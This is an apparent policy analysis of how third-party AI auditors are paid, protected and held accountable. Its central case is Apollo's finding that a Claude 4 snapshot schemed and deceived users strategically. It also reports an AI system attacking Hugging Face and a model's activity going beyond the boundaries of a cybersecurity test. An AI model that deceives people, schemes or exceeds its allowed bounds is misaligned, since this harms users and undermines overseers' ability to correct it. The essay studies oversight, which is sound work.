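Anthropic published Apollo's conclusions in the Claude 4 system card on 22 May 2025. Apollo had found more strategic deception in the Claude 4 snapshot it tested than in any other frontier model it had studied. It did not think the snapshot could cause a catastrophe while scheming, and it found the snapshot worse than two earlier versions of Claude at sabotaging other AI models. But because the snapshot deceived people so often when deception was useful, Apollo advised "against deploying this model either internally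 or externally."

Anthropic accepted most of this. Its own staff had seen much the same behavior, and it called the increase over the previous Claude model highly concerning. But it objected that Apollo's scenarios were artificial and that most of them told the model to pursue a goal at any cost. It attributed the results largely to a defect that made the snapshot obey harmful instructions from whoever set it up. While investigating, it found that it had accidentally left out the only training dataset that dealt with such instructions. It didn't think the omission was the whole cause, and it made several changes to the training. Early snapshots had almost always complied when asked to help sell sham medical products, but the final model complied at the much lower rate of earlier Claude models.

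Anthropic released that final model without results from Apollo's tests on it. Based on similar tests of its own, the company expected the model to behave roughly like others already in use.

Apollo Research later checked this, with Anthropic's permission. *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* compares the released model with the snapshot on seven tests in each setting. Without the strong nudge, the released model schemed about half as often as the snapshot, but still more often than any of Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet models. With the nudge, it did better on four tests and worse on three, and the overall change was not statistically significant. The changes had helped, but Anthropic's expectation was too optimistic, at least on these tests.

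The fix for obedience to bad instructions made no clear difference in the setting with the most forceful instructions, possibly because the goals in Apollo's prompts were mostly benign. A model that has learned to refuse harmful orders could still go too far in pursuing a goal such as promoting renewable energy.

Apollo has said it remains unsure whether its advice was right or "overly cautious." In support of the advice, it cites the high rates of scheming, the snapshot's scheming even without the nudge, and behavior more aggressive than it had seen before. But it also notes that it didn't know how Anthropic had trained the model or what safeguards would surround it, and that its tests were hard to relate to ordinary use. Anthropic (2025) wrote in a later risk report that Apollo had not shared the full details of its evaluations. An auditor may have good reason to keep its tests private,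 since a developer could train a model to pass them, but doing so makes it harder for the developer to judge how seriously to take the result.

Anthropic was still training the model, so it probably lost very little by not deploying that snapshot. This makes the advice to wait easy to justify, even if the potential harm was only moderate. The advice would be more questionable if Anthropic had been ready to launch and had to give up three months of use.

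Anthropic changed the model before releasing it, so it did not simply override Apollo's advice either. But Apollo had also advised against internal deployment. Anthropic's risk report describes a week of internal use before the release, during which another AI model reviewed more than 95% of about 15,000 runs of Anthropic's coding tool. If that was the version Apollo tested, Anthropic disregarded that part of the advice. It is also impossible to tell how much Apollo's opinion contributed to the fix, because Anthropic had found the same problem itself.

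The episode changed how Apollo words its advice. Fortune (2025) reported that a third-party safety group had explicitly advised against deploying an early version of the model. Apollo found that people sometimes misunderstood the statement, which it had meant as a "soft recommendation" to investigate and do more safety training first. It then published the wording it would have preferred, in which it warns that everyday users would probably encounter deception and recommends finding the cause and doing more safety training before deployment. This version sets a condition for release, while the original simply advised against it. Davies's model predicted that experts worried about their reputation would leave conditions out. Here, public attention seems to have led the auditor to include one, perhaps because an unconditional warning is also risky for whoever gives it.

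### How often developers respond to findings

*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Casper, Singh, Kamachee and Raedler, Belfer Center, November 2026) is based on 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The researchers extracted every distinct finding about a frontier model, selected the serious ones and looked for a public response from the model's developer.

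| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| All findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that could be a safety hazard under developers' own frameworks | 211 |
| Findings that met the criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Of those, findings with a specific and proportionate documented response | 25 |

The other 154 findings, or 86% of those that met the criteria, had no such response. A response counted only if it was a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company publicly documented it and explicitly attributed it to the finding. The researchers found some uptake in government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action.

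Casper and his co-authors conclude that there is limited public evidence that companies respond consistently to outsiders' findings. This does not show that companies ignored 86% of serious warnings, because a developer may fix a problem and say nothing, or describe the fix without crediting the evaluator. For example, after SecureBio reported its preliminary findings on GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI supplied a safer variant. That exchange came after the study period, but under the study's definition it would count as a response only if OpenAI itself had publicly connected the change to the finding.

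Anthropic's treatment of Opus 4 would be hard to classify for the same reason. Anthropic published Apollo's finding and described several changes to the model, but it also said it had already noticed the problem. A coder could reasonably decide either way on whether to attribute the changes to Apollo.

A finding is also different from a recommendation to delay release. An academic who shows that a jailbreak works on a model already in use isn't asking anyone to delay its launch. The 86% therefore doesn't measure how often developers override recommendations to delay. That rate matters because it determines how far overrides weaken the reputational case for caution. Estimating it would require a list of such recommendations, and auditors have published very few of them.

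The count does matter for judging how valuable an auditor's caution is. If an auditor exaggerates the danger of a borderline result and the developer neither changes the model nor delays it, the public loses almost no benefits. The exaggeration may still do harm by making the next warning less credible.

### Embedded evaluators in the autumn of 2026

Most of the assessors described so far worked from outside the company, often on a nearly finished model. That began to change after OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught this incident, because it arose much earlier in development. In September Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same on the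 12th.

On 18 September, more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and staff of several auditing organizations. They asked that evaluators be independent of the developer, keep editorial control, have the same level of access as highly privileged employees, and be protected from retaliation. They also wanted companies to let evaluators speak directly to the board and publish their findings, with redactions only for a few listed reasons. They did not ask for the power to stop a release or for a formal right to recommend for or against one.

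The agreements OpenAI announced on 16 November fall short of this list. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organizations, each with its own subject.

| Organization | What it examines | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Whether models try to subvert human control during training, tests or internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it | Two reports, from which OpenAI can ask to redact confidential information |
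| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Selected lessons, though its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehavior during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a type of training by trial and reward | Not set out in OpenAI's outline of the project |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | A report with redactions and nothing about internal-only models |

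Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working within OpenAI for four months. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavorable. But Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's arrangement looks much like contract work. He also repeats a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

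Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (November 2026) gives the terms in the most detail. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff can study a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the models' raw reasoning. OpenAI approves the staff beforehand and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It says its staff's access is not comparable to an employee's.

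Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that nobody in the program could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the organizations seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to employees outside the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. By early December, Apollo had also complained. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, and that Apollo might therefore be unable to tell whether models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect it.

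None of the published terms gives an assessor a say over release. Transluce comes closest, because it has access to the Safety and Security Committee, the board committee that can delay a launch. The committee will get Transluce's complete, unredacted findings and could act on anything alarming in them. Transluce can also take disputes over access and redactions to the committee. But Transluce is reviewing the quality of OpenAI's tests, and Apollo will report on four months of training and internal use. Neither schedule is tied to a launch, so neither organization has to give a yes or no on release by a certain date.

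Apollo Research prefers to test safety claims that developers make, such as a claim that training did not reward subversion. This could tie its work more closely to release decisions, because a developer that relies on a claim to justify a release would have to explain itself if an auditor rejected the claim. It also leaves less room for auditors to be cautious to protect their reputations, because they only have to decide whether the evidence supports a specific claim, without weighing all the benefits and dangers of a release.

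### Holds that never become public

The published record could also omit some recommendations to hold a release, because developers have considerable control over what auditors reveal. OpenAI's sample contract terms from 2025 require written approval before an assessor publishes anything based on an unreleased model. OpenAI says it reviews such publications for confidentiality and accuracy.

Some recent arrangements give auditors more freedom to publish. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR non-public information for its Frontier Risk Report and let it publish without their approval. METR still removed some supporting context without marking each omission. The paper also discusses exit clauses, which let a developer back out of publication. These may persuade a reluctant company to take part, but they also let it keep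 adverse findings private, so the public learns only that a review took place.

If developers use such confidentiality clauses mostly after bad results, the public record will make auditors look more lenient than they are. Suppose an auditor recommends holding back four out of ten systems, and developers suppress half of those recommendations but none of the clearances. Outsiders would see two holds among eight opinions, or 25% instead of 40%. A suppressed hold can't affect the auditor's public reputation, but the developer will remember it and may choose another auditor next time. Confidentiality therefore weakens the public's influence on an auditor but not the developer's, which on balance favors leniency.

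### What evidence of over-caution would look like

The most direct evidence of over-caution would be a record of holds that later proved needless. Suppose it is efficient to release a system only if it has at least a 90% chance of going well. A well-calibrated auditor then holds only systems below 90%, so if developers released all of them unchanged, fewer than 90% should go well. A much higher success rate would suggest over-caution, but only if there were many cases. If each system had a 90% chance, twenty overridden holds in a row would all go well about 12% of the time. The probability of an unbroken run of successes falls below 5% only at 29 cases.

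Opus 4 can't add a case to such a record, because Anthropic changed the model before release. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a similar model from Google, is a weak substitute. Apollo notes that it had not yet tested Gemini when it found much higher rates of scheming in the snapshot than in earlier models, so Gemini might have scored high too. Google had already made Gemini available to the public, and no catastrophe followed. This is weak evidence about Apollo's advice, because Apollo hadn't predicted a catastrophe. It was worried about models deceiving ordinary users, and people may not notice when that happens.

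Some reputational models predict that an auditor's threshold will rise as it becomes better known. Apollo's standing has clearly grown, and its chief executive has testified in the US Senate, but its conclusions haven't become more negative. Two of its five assessments before Opus 4 were broadly reassuring, compared with five of the ten since. These figures don't show a rising threshold, but they can't rule one out, because there are so few assessments and Apollo was testing different models with different tests.

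Researchers could also look for a change in auditors' assessments after a public failure, as they did with going-concern warnings after Enron. This would require a cleared system that failed, an auditor blamed for clearing it, and comparable assessments from before and after. Since auditors rarely clear anything explicitly, researchers would have to look for subtler changes, such as longer testing or more pessimistic wording for the same measured result.

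The new embedded arrangements might allow a more practical test. Transluce will write a full version of its findings for OpenAI's board committee and a redacted one for everyone else. If auditors regularly sounded more worried in public than in private about the same evidence, that would suggest they were protecting their reputation. Sounding less worried in public would suggest pressure from the developer. Because redactions could distort the comparison, a researcher would need to see both versions and know what OpenAI had asked to remove.

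Comparing several auditors on the same model would help too. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter recommends that companies encourage evaluators to explain how their conclusions differ. At present, auditors tend to cover separate subjects, such as biology, hacking or scheming, so an unfavorable report from one and a favorable report from another may both be correct.

All of these tests work only if there is an agreed way to measure the danger. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that there is one for the risk of AI escaping human control. She argues that talk of auditing is premature because companies don't yet make structured claims that anyone could verify, and researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to undermine its overseers. High scores on alignment tests may only show that training taught the model to do well on them. If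 she is right, outsiders would struggle to recognize a good auditor, let alone an over-cautious one. Apollo has a similar concern about its own earlier tests, which don't separate what a model can do from what it is inclined to do.

### Whether the incidents of 2026 hurt auditors

In the economic models, an auditor becomes cautious because a failure damages its reputation. Several AI agents misbehaved seriously and publicly in 2026, so that year is the best test so far of whether real auditors respond this way.

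The Hugging Face incident didn't fit the pattern because it arose during development, before an outside auditor would normally have tested a final version. No auditor could be blamed for clearing the model. METR gained a larger role by investigating the incident, and companies that had used outside testers sparingly promised to bring them inside. The incident seems to have increased demand for auditors in general, but that might change if the next one involves a model that a named auditor had vouched for.

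Other incidents occurred during outside testing itself. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that two testing partners had identified cases in which a model's activity went beyond the boundaries of a cybersecurity evaluation. Evaluators sometimes test models with reduced safeguards to find out what they can do, and the controls around these tests had not kept up with the models. Such incidents could embarrass an auditor for careless testing rather than bad advice, so they give auditors a reason to build stronger test environments or attempt less ambitious tests, but no particular reason to recommend more holds. OpenAI concluded that the industry should work more closely with outside evaluators, and its agreements with four assessors, who would be more deeply involved, followed in November.

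So the incidents provide little evidence that auditors are penalized for failures. No auditor appears to have lost work because a system it cleared did harm. Fear of losing work could still affect auditors even if none has, but nobody has measured that fear.

### The charge of alarmism

In the autumn of 2026, critics attacked auditors mostly over their personal and professional ties. Curi reports that critics objected to METR staff's links with both AI developers and effective altruism. One of the people who led the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also recently left to work at METR. Some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing safety groups too close to the top companies.

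These complaints imply opposite biases, since a group that shares effective altruists' fears of AI catastrophe might exaggerate danger, while one that is friendly with developers might play it down. METR has mainly responded to the concern about closeness to developers, saying that it takes no funding from frontier labs and that Christiano joined the board only after the investigation had ended. Companies and safety officials add that AI research has always been a small community and that former lab employees are well suited to evaluating models. None of these replies addresses the charge that evaluators exaggerate danger.

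Apollo's published conclusions suggest that it is not determined to raise the alarm, though this evidence is incomplete. In December 2025, it told the public that GPT-5.2 was unlikely to be capable of causing a catastrophe by scheming. It also reopened its most famous warning and admitted that it might have been too cautious. But people with a strong prior belief in danger can be scrupulous about results and still choose which dangers to look for, and Apollo looks for scheming because it thinks scheming is a serious threat.

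Some critics think evaluators aren't alarmed enough. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that evaluators have reversed the burden of proof by letting companies continue until someone shows that a particular system is dangerous. On this view, developers should have to show that a system is safe before they build it, and an auditor that merely reports its test results has already conceded too much. These critics put the possible loss so high that almost no frontier system could meet the threshold for release. Some officials who distrust effective altruists would put it far lower. The two groups could read the same Apollo report and disagree about whether the auditor was too strict, and further testing of the model would not settle their disagreement.

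Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, also found many open questions about the state of the science and about evaluators' independence. The scientific questions make the ones about independence harder to settle, because when a conclusion rests on judgement, people have to decide whether they trust the auditor. If anyone could rerun a test and get the same answer, it would matter much less whom auditors had married or where they had hired their staff.

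## How AI auditors are paid, and the rules against contingent fees

The main evaluators publish at least an outline of their income. METR relies on donations from foundations and individuals, and has not accepted funding from AI companies. It also receives support from Britain's AI Security Institute and a small part of its income from a contract to advise the European AI Office. But METR uses "significant free tokens" from developers, meaning free use of their models, both for evaluations and for its own research. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder named this free access as one of the organization's conflicting incentives. At that time, METR was also willing to accept donations from developers' employees, other than senior decision-makers, as long as these donations made up less than half of its funding. It now refuses money from anyone who works for a frontier company.

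Apollo Research charges for its work. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluation should grow into an established industry and that evaluators should therefore earn a fair market price. Beyond these fees, Apollo accepts no grants or investments from organizations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate, and staff with a financial interest in one of these organizations do not work on its evaluation. Apollo has also received charitable funding, including a $2,178,700 grant described in Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research General Support*. Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, and that a separate team would build safety products, starting with software for monitoring AI agents.

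SecureBio's income is more mixed. It asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and takes nothing from others, and it discloses which applies in each public report. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* also mentions grants from the frontier developers' industry forum, a multi-year grant from Coefficient Giving (the new name of Open Philanthropy), and income from licensing its evaluations to several frontier labs. The European Commission and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have both hired it to develop tests for biological threats, according to SecureBio (2026).

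*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that the developers had done 68% of them themselves. The money for the outside evaluations came from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and in some cases from developers that the evaluator was helping to assess. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving gave $22.7 million in October 2026 to Epoch AI, a research group that runs AI benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Support Us* page. An evaluator that refuses developers' money may therefore depend on two or three foundations instead. A foundation that pays for evaluations because it fears an AI catastrophe seems unlikely to drop an evaluator for being too careful.

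OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors in money, free use of its models, or both, though some decline. It says that payment never depends on an assessment's results. However, its sample contract treats its terms as confidential, so outsiders mostly have to rely on what the two parties say about them.

### What the rules forbid

The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of September 2026 lists minimum conditions for embedded evaluators, including that they refuse any payment or reward "contingent on the evaluator's findings." The letter also opposes evaluators that a frontier company owns or governs, or that do other significant business with one. It cites AEF-1 as an example of how to put such conditions into practice. METR's *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025) describes AEF-1 as a standard on the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations.

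SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1, has a conflict-of-interest commitment never to take on work in which "any funding is contingent on the results." Apollo's policy rules out pay that depends on the outcome of its work. Evaluators and at least one major developer have already rejected contingent fees in their published terms. However, these terms are voluntary, and the letter's signatories signed only for themselves.

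A success fee breaks the letter's rule, and SecureBio's and Apollo's as well, because it depends partly on what the auditor concludes. A supporter of success fees could object that the fee depends only on what happens after release, which the auditor doesn't control. But suppose a developer releases a system and nothing goes wrong. An auditor that cleared the system collects the fee, while one that advised a hold and was ignored gets nothing. The system, the release and the outcome are the same in both cases, so only the auditor's conclusion can explain the difference in pay.

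The developer could drop the clearance condition and promise, say, $200,000 after any harmless release, whatever the auditor advised. That would satisfy the letter's wording if the auditor's advice had no effect on release. But if an objection cut the chance of release from 100% to 40%, an auditor who thought a release 95% likely to be harmless would lose $114,000 in expected fees by objecting. This incentive to stay silent grows with the auditor's influence over release.

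Many auditors only report measurements and never clear a model for release. To pay them a success fee, a developer would first have to define clearance, for example as a refusal rate above 95%. The auditor would then be paid for a particular test result, which the letter forbids even more plainly.

### Failure protection and pay for accuracy

Failure protection looked cheaper than a success fee in the economic models, but as a cash payment it fails the same test. If a released system does harm, the auditor receives the money only if it had cleared the release.

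A guarantee of future work complies with the rules against contingent fees if it holds whatever the auditor concludes and whatever happens afterwards. In its letter, the Forum asks for similar funding arrangements, so that evaluators can trust they will still have money after reaching unflattering conclusions. A guarantee could also protect an auditor's income after a clearance that turned out badly. In the static benchmark, the reputational wedge is proportional to how much the adviser values reputation. If half of that value came from future income, and a contract guaranteed that income, the wedge would fall from 0.02 to 0.01. Unlike a success fee, a guarantee can't push the benchmark adviser's threshold below the efficient level, because at most it makes reputation irrelevant. It would also reduce the fear of losing a client after a hold. But an auditor with guaranteed work has less reason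 to do it well, so somebody else has to check the quality.

Pay for accuracy is harder to classify. The Gujarat pollution trial paid auditors more when their readings matched the back-checks. Their pay changed with their findings, so a literal reading of the letter would ban the bonus. But the rule is presumably meant to stop auditors from raising their expected pay by leaning toward good or bad news, and this bonus gave them no way to do that.

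*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes a narrower rule that would ban both pay that depends on a favorable result and extra pay for finding more failures.

| Form of payment | Does pay depend on the auditor's conclusion? | Which conclusion does it favor? |
|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | No | Neither |
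| Success fee | Yes | Clearance |
| Cash after a failed clearance | Yes | Clearance |
| Work guaranteed whatever the auditor concludes | No | Neither |
| Bounty for each flaw found | Yes | Finding flaws |
| Bonus for matching an independent retest | Yes | Neither |

The letter's wording excludes four of these payments. Kalkar and colleagues' wording allows one of the four, the accuracy bonus, and excludes the other three, so it is the better rule if independent retests are available. The Forum could get the same result by adding an exception for bonuses that a third party calculates from a retest.

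### Repeat business

None of these rules covers a common contingent reward, the chance of being hired again. Kalkar and colleagues argue that evaluators who compete for developers' business have a reason to be lenient, as credit rating agencies did before 2008.

This pressure could easily be as large as the reputational one. The hypothetical auditor whose reputation was worth up to $10 million expected to lose about $211,000 by clearing a system with a 90% chance of going well. If one developer's future contracts are worth $2 million to that auditor, and advising a hold reduces the chance of keeping them by 11 percentage points, a hold costs it an expected $220,000 and the two pressures roughly cancel. The prospect of keeping those contracts already works like a success fee, so adding an actual one would make the auditor too lenient.

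Taking no fees doesn't fully solve this, because METR still needs developers to give it access to their models. Selling other products can also push an auditor toward either caution or leniency. Apollo, for example, sells monitoring software. A company that sells monitoring gains if its evaluations convince people that AI agents need to be monitored, but if developers were major customers, it would also have a reason not to offend them. Kalkar and colleagues would bar auditors from selling remedies or advice to the companies they evaluate, much as American law restricts what financial auditors can sell their clients.

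### Pooled funds and assigned auditors

Several proposals would stop developers from paying their own auditors directly. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, suggest that frontier developers each put 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. At 2025 levels, each of the top companies would contribute $10 million to $50 million, similar to what large American companies pay for financial audits. An independent non-profit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Assessors who worked with a single company would have to rotate after a set period.

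Koivula and Tlaie want the developers' industry forum to start the fund, which would leave its survival up to the companies. Kalkar and colleagues point to the same weakness in Meta's Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews the company's content decisions. Meta can't take back the $130 million it put into a trust to pay for the board's first six years, but the board still relies on Meta to refill the trust. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore make contributions compulsory by law, as they are for the body that oversees American financial auditors.

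In their version, one body would decide which organizations qualify as auditors, and a separately governed administrator would collect the money and assign the work. Auditors would bid by submitting a plan for the evaluation. The administrator would compare costs only among bids that were technically good enough, and would pay when the auditor reached agreed milestones. It wouldn't see the findings. A company could object to its auditor because of a documented conflict or a lack of qualifications, but it couldn't pick a replacement. Part of the fund would pay for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original auditor could veto.

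The Gujarat trial, which combined random assignment and central payment with back-checks, supports the general idea. But Gujarat had many interchangeable firms measuring the same pollutants. Kalkar and colleagues describe qualified AI evaluators as few and closely connected with developers' staff. Evaluators also specialize, and if only two organizations can test whether a model can help someone make biological weapons, assigning one of them at random doesn't change much. Random assignment also wouldn't answer critics who think most evaluators share the same beliefs about AI risk.

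A pooled fund mainly corrects leniency, and it could make over-caution worse. Surgeons became over-cautious when their names were attached to bad outcomes and nobody could make them operate. An assigned auditor with a public record would be in a similar position, since the developer could no longer drop it for being too strict. In the economic models, an auditor with no clients to please and no stake in the outcome holds back nearly every release. Real auditors care about outcomes, so the effect would be smaller, but the fund's designers should expect some increase in caution.

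Two features of the plan by Kalkar and colleagues would help. Audit findings would serve as evidence for regulators, courts and buyers, so the auditor wouldn't recommend for or against release. The oversight body would also judge auditors by whether they used suitable methods and supported their conclusions, not by whether something later went wrong. But the plan also lets auditors report that the evidence was insufficient, so that a company can't pass by withholding information. This is sensible, but no later event can prove such a report wrong, so it would appeal to an auditor worried about its reputation. Quality reviewers would need to examine these reports as closely as favorable ones.

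### Protection from retaliation and lawsuits

Researchers who test models without a developer's approval risk losing access or facing legal threats, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026). Longpre and colleagues called in 2024 for a safe harbor for evaluators. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks for protection from retaliatory lawsuits when an evaluator has used reasonable methods. Koivula and Tlaie would add penalties for companies that retaliate and a protected channel for reporting interference.

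Fear of the developer makes an auditor more lenient, so these protections counter leniency, and they don't excuse careless work. They are hard to enforce when a developer retaliates by not renewing a contract, because it can always say it wanted a different kind of expertise. A fixed term or an assigned auditor deals with this better than a ban on retaliation, because nobody has to prove the developer's motive.

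Lawsuits from people harmed by a cleared system make an auditor more cautious, as they may have done for the rating agencies after the Dodd-Frank Act. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that two members of Congress released in June 2026, would protect licensed auditors from lawsuits except in cases of willful misconduct. This form of failure protection would cost the developer nothing, because it works by removing harmed people's right to sue the auditor in all other cases.

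Suppose an auditor without immunity would owe $2 million whenever a system it cleared did harm. For a system with a 90% chance of going well, that is an expected cost of $200,000, about the same as the reputational loss in the earlier example. Immunity would remove that cost and make the auditor noticeably more willing to clear systems, but it would also remove a reason to be careful. If two more weeks of testing cut the share of clearances that fail from 6% to 4%, liability would make that testing worth another $40,000 to the auditor, and immunity would remove this incentive. The draft would exempt everything short of willful misconduct, so it would protect even a negligent auditor.

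A better compromise would be to give immunity to auditors that followed an approved testing plan. This would protect careful auditors from liability for bad luck while keeping careless ones liable. But a court would need accepted standards to judge whether an auditor had been careful, and Kalkar and colleagues note that AI evaluation mostly lacks validated methods.

### Insurers that bear the losses

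*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil 2026) proposes that the law require frontier developers to carry liability insurance. The insurer would assess the developer's safety itself or hire an independent firm to do it. An insurer profits from accurate assessments because it loses money on claims if it sets its price too low and loses the customer if it sets its price too high. Weil's main precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, which began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers who needed to know which electrical equipment would start fires.

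An insurer shares the losses from a release but not the profits, so it would be over-cautious if it simply had a veto. Having already collected the premium, it would gain nothing by allowing a release and might have to pay claims, so it would do best to refuse every release.

The problem largely disappears if the insurer can charge for each release, because the premium gives it a reason to approve. Suppose a good release is worth $100 million to the developer and a bad one does $900 million of harm, so release is efficient only if the chance of it going well is at least 90%. The insurer covers all the harm and charges what it expects to pay in claims. At a 92% chance of going well, insurance costs $72 million and the developer expects to gain $92 million, so it buys the insurance and releases the system. At 85%, insurance costs $135 million for an expected gain of $85 million, so the developer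 holds the system back. The developer breaks even at 90%, and the insurer doesn't need to know how much the release is worth to set the premium.

Changing the assumptions moves the threshold in both directions:

| Insurance arrangement | Lowest chance of success at which the developer releases |
|---|---|
| Full cover, priced at expected claims | 90% |
| The insurer adds 30% because the risk is uncertain | 92% |
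| Half of the $100 million benefit goes to users, not the developer | 95% |
| Cover stops at $300 million and the developer can't pay the rest | 75% |

An insurer can cause over-caution by charging extra for uncertainty, which Weil expects and welcomes as a tax on opacity. The developer can also be over-cautious, because it pays for all of the harm through its premium but doesn't receive all of the benefit. The last row shows the danger of leniency when harm exceeds the cover.

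Weil imagines year-long policies that cover all of a developer's operations. A new frontier training run or an unexpected jump in capabilities would prompt a new assessment and perhaps a new price, but the existing policy would cover ordinary updates. For those updates, the insurer would be close to having a veto and earning no extra premium. It could insist on more safeguards at little cost to itself, at least until the developer looked for another insurer at the end of the year.

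An insurer also has a financial interest that the Forum's letter would not allow an evaluator, because it earns a premium only if it agrees to provide cover. If the insurer hired an outside auditor for a flat fee, the auditor would not share that interest and would have a client that wants an accurate answer. Competition between insurers would also provide some evidence about whether an auditor was too cautious, which holding back a release does not. If a rival sold the same cover for half the price and still made money over many policies, the first insurer's auditor was probably too pessimistic.

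That comparison would take years, and it works only for fairly common losses. Weil acknowledges that an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor in an extreme catastrophe, because the claims would bankrupt it. He notes that COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, far more than private insurers could cover. For such risks he would require insurers to disclose their assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep some public oversight. He might also make every frontier developer pay a share of any catastrophe that one of them causes, as American nuclear operators must after an accident. He argues that precautions against ordinary losses, such as better containment, also reduce extreme risks. This is plausible for a breach like the one at Hugging Face, but less so for a model helping someone build a biological weapon, because that might cause no insurable losses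 before an enormous one.

Critics also doubt that insurers could set a sensible price with no history of losses. Weil replies that insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before they had such a history. Koivula and Tlaie see a role for insurance in the long run but expect difficulty because AI risks are global and could hit many customers at once. Kalkar and colleagues give insurers a smaller role, in which they would use audit findings but not hire the auditor.

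### Current laws and bills

American lawmakers have mostly taken up another idea, the independent verification organization, which is a private auditor that the government licenses or approves. Kalkar and colleagues surveyed the legislation as it stood in October 2026.

| Measure | Status | What it does | Terms on independence or liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | Lets auditors apply for official status, but doesn't make developers use them | Applicants must show independence |
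| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | Sets up a voluntary pilot with up to five approved auditors | Verification can help a company defend itself in civil cases |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Requires yearly audits of large frontier developers from 2028 | Auditors must be financially independent of frontier companies |
| Ohio HB 628 | Introduced December 2025 | Would create a voluntary license | The state could revoke the license of an auditor that lost its independence |
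| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Would require audits of frontier models twice a year | Auditors would be immune except for willful misconduct |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress July 2026 | Would require assessments of the largest developers every six months | The Commerce Department would license the auditors |

California also passed AB 1405, which requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. The bipartisan FRONTIER AI Act was still a bill in October. The survey mentions no explicit ban on contingent fees in any of these measures.

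Illinois comes closest to regulating auditors' pay. Its law, as quoted in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, requires large developers to "annually retain a third party" to audit their compliance. The developer hires the auditor, which must be financially independent of it. A flat fee is presumably acceptable, since otherwise no one could do the job, but a fee that depended on a successful launch would be hard to reconcile with financial independence. The auditor also checks whether the developer has complied with the law, not whether it should release a particular model, so there would be no release approval for a success fee to reward. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI similarly requires signatories to use qualified, independent outside evaluators for model evaluations.

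Weil's main criticism of the American measures is that developers would typically still choose and pay their auditors. He considers this worse when a good audit also protects the developer in court, because the developer then has a reason to do only what earns that protection, rather than take every precaution worth its cost. An earlier version of SB 813 would have given developers this protection against some lawsuits. Supporters reply that the government can revoke the license of an auditor that grades too generously. Weil answers that a government with enough expertise to notice this would hardly need private auditors.

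Kalkar and colleagues instead criticize most of these measures for covering only frontier models and catastrophic risks. They cite a draft bill from Anthropic under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Under that bill, an auditor could find many problems with a system without affecting its release.

Licensing could also add to over-caution. If a regulator revokes licenses mainly after a cleared system fails, an auditor risks its whole business each time it clears a system and nothing when it recommends a hold. The quality reviews that Kalkar and colleagues propose would be more even-handed, because the oversight body would examine a random sample of audits as well as those that led to complaints. That body could catch an auditor whose warnings went beyond its evidence, even if the developer had heeded them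 and no one learned what the release would have done.
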